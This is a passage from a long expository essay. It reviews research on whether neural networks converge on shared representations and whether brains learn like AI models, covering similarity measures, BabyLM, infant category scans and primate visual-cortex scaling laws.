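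Simplicity can make the link between behaviour and structure more robust. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers, which are machines with hidden states that receive actions and produce observations. For example, a two-state machine can alternate between printing 0 and 1 for as long as it receives the instruction "continue". A four-state machine can produce the same output, and merging its states in pairs turns it into the two-state machine.

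Some transducer behaviours can be implemented in different ways whose states cannot be mapped to each other, even approximately. But if the machines are linear and as small as possible, a small difference in behaviour means at most a proportionally small difference in structure. Cifuentes proved a similar result for predictive machines, whose next state follows from the current state, the action and the observation. These results support the idea that a preference for small models makes their internal structures more alike. Applying them to AI requires assuming that trained networks contain such minimal machines. Experiments have found partial signs of the predictive kind, but none has found the linear kind.

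### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known case for convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's story of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. Huh and colleagues compare images and text to these shadows and propose three pressures that could lead different networks to the same model of the underlying world.

Training on many tasks is one pressure towards similar representations, because each added task rules out some of the representations that worked for the earlier ones. Many features distinguish a bird from a car, but fewer also help to name the bird's species and predict its flight. Huh and colleagues connect this with the contravariance principle, which the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed. Under this principle, hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones.

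The principle is plausible, but a problem with few solutions can still have very different ones. The equation x² = 4 has only two, and they have opposite signs. Adding tasks also never rules out a change to the representation that a later layer can undo, as with the two adders. The principle is therefore a better reason to expect capable networks to contain the same information than to expect them to arrange it the same way.

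Capacity is another pressure. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to come close to it, whereas two small networks may end up with different approximations, like the two learners that fitted straight lines to x². The remaining pressure is simplicity bias. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen as networks grow, leaving larger networks fewer solutions.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations, some made close together in time and others picked independently. It gives each observation a list of numbers and uses f(a) · f(b) to estimate the log odds that a and b were close together. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate satisfies

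f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. If a dog is in view 10 per cent of the time, a lead 5 per cent, and both 4 per cent, it is ln(0.04 / 0.005), or about 2.1. For unrelated things it is 0. The table of these products for all pairs is called a kernel, and it determines every list up to rotation and reflection.

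Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events share an image or a sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so the two pairs have the same mutual information. A learner that sees only images will therefore arrive at the same kernel as one that sees only text.

This derivation doesn't use a simplicity prior, because the data and the training objective together determine the kernel. Its weak point is the assumption that events, images and sentences match one to one. Many captions fit the same photograph, and it is hard to convey the idea "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept this and expect that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how closely their representations can agree.

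### The first measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using photographs of places, counting how often two models placed the same photographs nearest to a given one. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. The researchers then compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models.

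The highest scores for these pairs were only about 0.16, which means that even the best-matched language and vision models agreed, on average, on fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, as their account predicts. Huh and colleagues also found that how often colours occur together in images gives roughly the same arrangement of colours as how often they occur together in text, and that both resemble human colour perception.

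### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons, one of which is width, the number of units in a layer. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows (inputs) and d columns (units), centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score of roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated tables score about 0.5 if they have 1,024 columns each, and about 0.8 if they have 4,096. Real network activity is less spread out than random numbers, so the effect is usually smaller. The chance score for shared k nearest neighbours is k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

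The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so having more pairs makes a high score by luck more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both. They shuffled the captions so that images no longer matched them, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded as a threshold:

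corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

If the score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, for example, the corrected score is 0.20. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely similarity followed the language model's ability:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with ability, before | Correlation with ability, after |
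|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which finds the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend towards agreement about the whole arrangement of inputs mostly disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained. The trend towards sharing neighbours survived, but the models didn't agree on the distances even between nearby inputs. So Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because identical arrangements always have the same neighbours, but arrangements can have the same neighbours without being identical.

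### How fine the agreement is

How well shared nearest neighbours measure fine-grained agreement between two networks depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a car may just be the other vehicles. Among millions, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for a vision model and captions that mention the same make for a language model, which are both reasonable groupings but don't overlap.

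Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured how much this matters:

| Models compared | Inputs searched | Share of the ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision and language | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Two vision models, or two language models | 1 million to 15 million | 0.35 to 0.62 |

The agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1 per cent of inputs, and so grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. By this standard, the shared neighbours that remained after the Aristotelian correction are evidence of coarse agreement.

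The high scores in the last row show that separately trained models that receive the same kind of data agree considerably on fine detail, even among millions of inputs. Some of that agreement may come from overlapping training data or closely related designs, since one pair was two sizes of the same language model.

Longer captions only partly closed the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from a thousand classes, and agreement between the vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point it was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, which gives most weight to the largest differences, but only 51 to 58 per cent by representational similarity analysis (RSA). Within single classes, the RSA figure was higher, at 77 to 85 per cent,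 so the gap does not arise simply because the models agree on broad categories and differ on fine detail.

They also ran 55 language models through the original test to see whether better ones still agree more with vision models. The newer models did not continue the trend when ability was measured by benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the Wikipedia captions were too short and noisy to show the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after an AI model shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Skill at mathematics did not correlate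 significantly with similarity to the vision model.

With the detailed captions, vision and language models shared more than 30 per cent of their neighbours, compared with about 50 per cent for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 inputs at a time, so their reply supports the trend without showing that the agreement is fine-grained.

Captions can also make agreement look too low. A single caption mentions some parts of a scene and leaves out others, which has the same effect as noise in a brain recording. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of each scene to estimate this effect and divided it out:

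measured CKA = CKA between average representations × reliability of images × reliability of text

The measured score is 0.35 if the averages have a CKA of 0.5, the images are perfectly reliable and the text has a reliability of 0.7. The correction changed the ranking of the models. When Kutlu used single captions, a text model with 22 million parameters matched the vision model better than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After the correction, it fell behind one family of language models on a set of video clips. Rankings based on one caption per image therefore partly reflect how sensitive each model is to wording.

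### Why neighbours can match when distances do not

Networks may share a list of attributes but give them different importance. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model the representation of an input as

representation = sum over its attributes of (importance × direction) + noise

An input has the same attributes in every model, but the importance of each attribute, its direction and the noise depend on the model. For example, a dog and a cat might share the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet", while a guitar has none of these. A model that weights "animal" heavily and one that weights "pet" heavily will produce different exact distances, but in both the cat will be closer to the dog than the guitar is. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if the noise and the overlap between directions are small enough, the number of shared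 attributes largely determines which inputs are close neighbours.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a representation down into a few active features at a time. These features often matched better between vision and language models than the original representations did. They also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The noise seems to shrink as one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times as common would have a tenth of the noise. "Enough data" therefore means enough data about each thing, and networks may agree closely about dogs long before they agree about an obscure tool.

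### What training treats as the same thing

A network's objective can matter as much as its data. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar codes to two views of the same thing. A second part of the objective prevents them from giving every input the same code. The views might be two people's captions of one scene, or two copies of one caption with different words hidden.

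Balestriero and LeCun proved that JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same code up to a rotation, under certain conditions. The pairs of views must connect the same states of the world in both kinds of data, every observation must reveal its state completely, and training must reach the best possible solution, which must be unique up to rotation. The proof is short because, under these conditions, learning from images and learning from text are the same mathematical problem in different notation. Later theorems relax some of the conditions and bound how far the codes can then differ.

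In one experiment, they trained text encoders of the same size on the same captions and changed only the objective. They then compared each encoder with a separately trained image encoder:

| What the text encoder learned to do | Shared neighbours | Share of the code that the scene explains |
|---|---|---|
| Match different captions of one image | 0.062 | 80% |
| Match two altered copies of one caption | 0.047 | 66% |
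| Predict the next word | 0.042 | 61% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.010 | |

Encoders that saw only one caption at a time used more of their code for the caption's particular wording, which no image contains. They had the same captions and almost the same design as the other encoders, but learned noticeably different representations because their objectives treated different things as equivalent. This is a problem for the claim that a simplicity prior and enough data settle what a network learns.

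The effect also appeared at a larger scale, with text from 940 million web images. An encoder of 109 million parameters shared 0.184 of its neighbours with a vision model, compared with 0.154 for a language model of 72 billion parameters. This comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because an AI system that could see the images wrote two of the three descriptions of each image. In a fairer test that used the same texts for both objectives, matching descriptions reached the same similarity as predicting the next word with 42 times fewer training samples.

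In practice, trained networks can still fall well short of what the theorem predicts. *DuoJEPA* (2026) trained two encoders on different kinds of satellite image and looked for a rotation between their codes. When the encoders were trained together to translate between their codes, the rotation found the matching image about 70 per cent of the time. A rotation worked far less well for separately trained encoders, though still better than chance (0.25 per cent). *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that a basic JEPA objective allows any reversible linear map between two solutions, so without extra constraints one can't expect them to differ only by a rotation.

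### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have also studied whether networks follow the same steps, looking closely at modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, so 8 + 10 = 6 on a 12-hour face. Small networks learn to do this perfectly by placing the numbers around circles, but they seem to use the circles in two different ways.

In the "clock" algorithm, a network adds the angles of the two numbers, like turning a clock hand by one angle and then the other. In the "pizza" algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle contains it. The midpoints of 2 and 4 and of 1 and 5 both lie towards 3, while the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for 0 and 6, whose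 midpoint is the centre of the circle, but using several circles with different arrangements of the numbers helps with such cases.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) explains that the clock algorithm requires the network to multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which common network units calculate easily. Changing the architecture and training settings affected which algorithm appeared, and some networks contained both. These differences looked like strong evidence against convergence, because the networks computed the same function on the same data.

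McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem finds a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both groups. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining the groups from several circles identifies the answer. After the researchers relabelled the numbers to put each circle in ordinary order, neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks responded in much the same way.

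This is convincing evidence for a shared strategy, but the networks differ in how they carry it out. A network with one hidden layer and no learned input codes uses about n/2 circles for n numbers, while deeper networks, or ones that learn their input codes, need only a number of circles that grows with log n. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number of circles changes.

Different training runs can also produce different circles. With 59 numbers, one circle might have them in their usual order, so that 0 is next to 1 and 58. On another, where adding 1 moves five places around the circle, 0 is next to 12 and 47. Two networks that relied on these circles would use the same algorithm, but 0 would have different neighbours in each. Low similarity between representations is therefore weak evidence that two systems use different algorithms.

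### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even repeated runs of the same training can produce networks that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In a 2020 study, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took a pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model, and trained it 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

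The researchers then tested the networks on sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. The networks' accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The training data contained few examples that could distinguish the word-matching shortcut from a rule based on grammar, so small chance differences in training determined how far each network relied on the shortcut.

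BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and larger models trained on more varied text make this mistake much less often. But the experiment shows that equal scores on familiar inputs are poor evidence that two networks have learned the same function, even when they share the same design, data and most of their starting weights.

### The same picture from different insides

The most direct challenge to convergence inside networks is the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2025. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they found interesting. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train others to draw the same pictures.

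The outputs were almost identical, but the internal representations were very different. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted several unrelated parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation "fractured" because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several separate pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with one another. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make it harder for them to generalise or learn new things.

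Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that systems can behave alike without sharing internal structure. One reply, based on the contravariance principle, is that drawing one fixed picture is an easy task with many solutions, while a large model must handle an enormous variety of inputs with the same weights, which should leave fewer solutions. That may well be right, but nobody has shown that variety alone prevents fractured internal structure. The Picbreeder networks also evolved through many other pictures before producing the skull, whereas the networks trained by gradient descent had the skull as their target from the start. The way a system came to compute a function can therefore affect its internal organisation, even when the function is almost the same.

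## Whether the brain is the same kind of learner with the same data

Premise 3 holds that the brain is the same kind of learner as an AI model and that their data come from the same world. A language model starts with random weights, and training on trillions of words adjusts them to reduce one measure of error. A child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, hears tens of millions of words, and learns while hungry, curious or afraid. These differences in prior, data and objective matter only if they lead the two learners to different functions.

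### Inborn mechanisms or one learning algorithm

Cannell describes the brain as a universal learning machine that starts with a small prior and learns nearly everything else. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby developed the contrasting theory of evolved modularity, which Steven Pinker popularised. It holds that people have separate inborn algorithms for language, physical objects, living things and social life. The convergence argument depends on something close to Cannell's view, because a learner with detailed inborn expectations could keep them wherever experience doesn't contradict them.

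Byrnes defends a compromise in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He thinks the universal learning machine is a good starting point for understanding the cortex, the striatum (which helps select actions) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). He prefers evolved modularity for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control hunger, breathing and other basic functions. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls the first group a learning subsystem, which models the world and makes plans, and the second a steering subsystem, which teaches the first. Byrnes estimates that over 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch, meaning that the output of this part is useless until it has learned something.

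A system can learn from scratch and still have a lot of inborn structure. Byrnes accepts that genes set the learning rules, the architecture and the main connections between regions. A convolutional network also learns from scratch, although the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together is built into its design. The data can also come from inside the body. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas, and blocking them disrupts the development of its visual cortex. A brain region could therefore learn something about vision before it receives any light.

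### What fits in a genome

Simple arithmetic rules out a complete inborn wiring diagram. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome contains at most

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes

An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. One bit can record only whether a single synapse is strong or weak. Recording which of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, for a total of 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Cannell concludes that people must learn most of their mental complexity.

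But a short description can specify a strong prior. Suppose a network layer turns one 100 × 100 pixel image into another. If every input pixel connects to every output pixel, the layer has 100 million weights. The instruction "use the same 5 × 5 filter everywhere" takes a line of code, leaves only 25 weights to learn, and excludes almost every function that the full layer could compute. Genes could similarly specify one growth rule for millions of cells. In simulations of this "genomic bottleneck", researchers compressed the weights of trained networks into much shorter codes. Some networks rebuilt from these codes performed nearly as well as the originals without any further training.

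The genome is also large compared with the code that defines an AI model. One per cent of it could hold 60 million bits, or nearly 200,000 lines of code, while a simple language model and its training procedure take fewer than a thousand lines. The capacity argument therefore shows that genes can't specify most connections one by one, but not that the brain's prior is weak or that it resembles a network's.

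### Rewired ferrets and consistent maps

Experiments on ferrets are the best-known evidence for a general learning algorithm in the cortex. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur reported redirecting nerve fibres in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. A companion study found that the animals could use the rewired cortex to see.

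A critic of Cannell's essay suggested that the brain might just be passing the signals on to its ordinary visual areas. Cannell replied that the researchers had recorded from the rewired cortex itself. But the rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than normal visual cortex, and the ferrets' vision was less sharp. The surgery may explain these differences, or auditory cortex may start with a structure better suited to sound. The experiments are strong evidence that a region's input shapes much of what it computes, but they don't rule out some inborn specialisation.

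Supporters of evolved modularity point out that the same abilities depend on roughly the same places in nearly everyone's brain. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* describes clusters in the visual cortex of adults and school-age children that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, places or words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people could not read until recently, so evolution can hardly have built a region for words. Learning must therefore be able to produce a consistent map, perhaps because genes fix which regions receive which signals. If the brain is a purely general learner, it is harder to explain why some people are very poor at recognising faces from birth and never fully catch up, despite a lifetime of practice.

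### Categories at two months

Brain scans of infants show that some of this organisation is present at two months of age. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed awake infants three pictures from each of 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. They obtained usable scans from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months, and compared them with scans of 17 adults.

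In infants' ventral visual cortex, a region adults use to recognise objects, pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories, even after a correction for size, shape and colour. The pattern of similarities between pictures correlated with the adult pattern at both two months (0.58) and nine months (0.65). The division between animate and inanimate things was weak at two months (a correlation of 0.20) and much clearer by nine months (0.55). An image network trained on photographs matched the infants' activity better than the same network with random weights.

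Two months is not much time to learn these categories. Even at ten waking hours a day, it amounts to about 600 hours, and young infants have blurred vision and poor colour perception. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the categories in that time or are born with a mechanism for separating them, and suggest a mixture of the two. The match with a trained network can't settle the question, because evolution could have built in features that the network had to learn.

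Another region on the side of the brain, which adults use to recognise objects, showed no reliable category structure at two months. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, Rhodri Cusack, one of the researchers, suggests that this region may need experience of reaching for things. O'Doherty adds that it may have some structure that differs between infants. She also cautions that distinguishing cats from other things does not mean infants know what a cat is.

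### A child's words

The difference in data is largest for language. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) write in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. A model trained on ten trillion words has seen about 200,000 times as many.

The difference in visual data is smaller. At ten waking hours a day, a five-year-old has had about 18,000 hours of visual experience. The eyes settle on a new point roughly three times a second, for a total of about 200 million glances. The largest public collections of web images contain several billion pictures, but many of the child's glances are at the same few rooms and faces.

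Two learners given different amounts of data can still learn the same function if both have enough. One way to test this is to train a model on only as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) extended the challenge from English to Dutch and Chinese.

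A common test uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and counts how often a model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. In the results that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and a group's majority answer is right 96 per cent of the time. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust rules of language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that is plausible for a person.

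The models do much worse on some rarer constructions that linguists cite as evidence for inborn grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, which gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner that has heard only short sentences like "The dog is hungry" could conclude that the first "is" always moves, which would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children learn the rule that depends on sentence structure, but small models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not. In another study that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, models trained on 10 to 50 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions.

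A child and a model trained on transcripts seem to draw different rules from similar data because their priors differ. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the child also knows what the sentences are about, and the transcripts leave most of that out. Models trained on trillions of words do form such questions correctly. So a child and a large model can reach nearly the same function for the grammar of ordinary sentences from very different amounts of data, and the model's extra data may make up for a less suitable prior.

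A small model learned about equally well from 4.3 million words of conversation with children and from the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as another sign that such models compute differently from children. The evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, the Tsimane people of Bolivia speak very little to their young children, who still learn to talk.

### Learning from a child's point of view

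Video from head-mounted cameras lets researchers train models on data closer to what a child sees and hears. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used 863 hours of such video to train one model that matches pictures with text and another that writes captions. They then tested whether each model could connect words and sentences with the right pictures, a test on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

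| Training data | Matching model | Caption-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Video from children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| The same photographs, with three quarters of the captions shuffled | 61.2% | 50.9% |

The main problem is that people rarely describe what a child is looking at. One measure of how well the words matched the picture, where 0 is random pairing and 1 is the maximum, gave 0.012 for the children's videos and 0.916 for the captioned photographs. Children learn words despite this mismatch, perhaps by using gaze, pointing and what they saw a moment earlier, none of which these models were designed to use. Similarly, *BabyVLM* (Wang, Chandra and Liu, 2025) reports better results from training on artificial child-directed captions than on video from infants.

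Models do much better at learning basic physical vision, which doesn't require words. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 868 hours of children's head-camera video. The network received one frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. Once the network was trained, the researchers could find an object by shifting one small patch of it and seeing which other parts the network predicted would move too.

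Without any labelled examples, the network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90 per cent accuracy. It also tracked motion in real videos about as well as some systems trained with labels. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did nearly as well on most tasks. The network's internal activity also predicted recordings from higher visual areas about 2 per cent less well than when the researchers trained it on a standard video collection, compared with a 10 per cent drop for a leading alternative.

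A child-sized amount of video is therefore enough for some visual abilities, given a suitable learner. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the architecture, learning algorithm and procedures for extracting answers are built in, while the content comes from experience. This is close to Byrnes's view of the cortex. However, people designed the procedures for extracting answers to suit the tasks in the test, and nobody knows whether infants have anything like them.

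### Prediction, reward and innate drives

Both brains and AI models learn partly by predicting what comes next, so they should learn many of the same regularities. But prediction tasks vary. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead of most of the second, the network performed substantially worse. Among the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, one that learned by filling in hidden words scored 80 per cent after 10 million words, while a standard next-word predictor scored 75 per cent after 100 million. Differences in the prediction task can therefore matter more than a tenfold difference in data, although learners with different tasks might still reach the same function given enough data.

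Reward has a more lasting effect. Byrnes thinks the brain calculates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, from innate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. These circuits are too crude to recognise most objects. For example, some evidence suggests that the human brainstem has an inborn face detector, but it seems to respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Cannell suggests that such detectors help the brain find the more accurate concepts the cortex later learns, so that an inborn drive can attach to them.

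Byrnes proposed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell found this reasonable. Five thousand lines of 40 characters each come to about 1.6 million bits, or 0.03 per cent of the genome's capacity. The genome therefore has ample room to specify complicated drives, even though it is far too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain.

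Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how many drives are inborn. Cannell thinks most human motives grow out of curiosity and "empowerment", which means keeping many options open. In his view, children learn to seek status because other people's opinions affect what they can do. Byrnes answers that an infant can't work out which actions will keep its options open, so evolution had to supply simpler substitutes, such as a fear of heights. He also expects people to have an inborn liking for certain landscapes, because using trial and error to learn where it is safe to live can be fatal.

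Byrnes's argument seems stronger for dangers that kill on the first mistake, and Cannell's for skills that a child can practise safely. Either way, drives affect what a person wants, and small inborn preferences can also change the data from which the rest of the brain learns. For example, an infant whose brainstem turns its eyes towards face-like patterns will see many more faces than a camera that points at random.

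### Energy, wiring, noise and the order of experience

Physical limits on the brain are more likely to change how it represents things than which function it computes. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and each nerve impulse uses a lot of energy. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that this may limit strong activity to fewer than 1 per cent of cortical neurons at a time. Suppose a system has to distinguish 100 objects. It could use 7 units in different combinations, with about 3 active on average, or 100 units with 1 active for each object. The 100-unit code saves energy if activity uses a lot of it, and the 7-unit code saves energy if maintaining units does. Both codes carry the same information, but similarity scores between them could be low.

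Short wiring saves space and energy, which helps explain why neurons with related roles often lie close together. Moving a neuron without changing its connections doesn't change the function it helps compute or the similarity scores, which don't depend on where units are. But saving wire by removing long connections can make some functions harder to learn.

Noise limits how finely a brain can distinguish inputs. Averaging over 100 neurons with independent noise cuts the noise to a tenth, so a brain can recover fine distinctions by using more neurons. It will tend to do this only where the precision is worth the extra neurons. Noise can also favour particular representations, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks that have to tolerate errors in their weights. Noise is unavoidable in a brain, whereas some AI training adds it deliberately.

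A child also experiences events in order and only once, while AI training usually shuffles the data and may repeat them. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the data doesn't affect the final posterior, but real networks often forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. Aw and colleagues tested whether order matters by training a network on the single child's videos once, in order of the child's age, with shuffling only within periods of up to a day. It did about as well as with ordinary training. In the BabyLM challenge, putting easier text first has not consistently helped, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to the architecture or training method worked best. So far, the order of experience seems to matter less than the objective, but 132 hours of video is a weak test of how order affects a lifetime of learning.

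### Whether the same limits produce the same solution

Cannell responds to many of these differences by arguing that brains and AI models are subject to the same physics and are both near the limits of efficiency. The idea works well for early vision. The retina emphasises edges, which is an efficient way to encode natural scenes, and many image networks also learn edge detectors in their first layers. When one efficient solution is much better than the alternatives, we can expect both evolution and engineering to find it.

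The claim that brains and AI models are the same kind of learner is less convincing for the brain as a whole, because brains and computers have different constraints. A synapse both stores information and helps process it, whereas most AI chips spend much of their energy moving weights between memory and processors. Engineers can copy a trained model in minutes, but every child has to learn anew. Evolution also has to build on what already exists. Human and octopus eyes both work well under the same laws of optics, but the nerve fibres in human eyes run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while those in octopus eyes run behind the cells and leave no blind spot.

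The ratio of storage to data is also very different. A five-year-old has about 2 million synapses for every word heard, or 20,000 if only 1 per cent of them handle language. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion words of training text has a tenth of a parameter per word. With so few words for its size, the child's brain has to rely more on its prior than the model does. This should matter little for things that both meet constantly, such as everyday grammar. It could matter a great deal for something like a first encounter with a snake, where a child has only a few inborn reactions and some general knowledge, while a model has read thousands of descriptions.

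## How closely vision models match the visual brain

Vision is a good place to test whether these differences matter, because researchers can show the same photograph to a network, a monkey and a person. In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes reach the cortex at area V1 and pass through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular angles in one small part of the view. Many neurons in IT respond to a kind of object, such as a face, across a much larger part of the view.

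### The result that suggested convergence

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues showed that a network trained only to recognise objects could predict the activity of IT neurons. They showed pictures of objects to macaques with implanted electrodes and ran the same pictures through the network. They used linear regression to find the combination of network units that best predicted activity at each recording site, as the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* describes. The network explained roughly half of the variance in this activity that the pictures caused.

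The network had received no brain data before the regression, and networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recall that in this work a network trained to recognise objects even matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. The contravariance principle offered a natural explanation. Recognising objects in any position and against any background is hard, so it may have few good solutions, and evolution and gradient descent had perhaps found the same one. If so, engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better image classifiers.

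### What more scale adds

That prediction held for a few years. To find out how far it goes, Gokce and Schrimpf (*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, 2024) trained more than 600 image networks under controlled conditions. They varied the design, the number of parameters and the number of training pictures, down to one per category. They used regression to predict recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in monkeys, and tested behaviour by comparing which objects the networks and primates confused with one another in 240 images.

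With C for the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, these curves fitted the scores:

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

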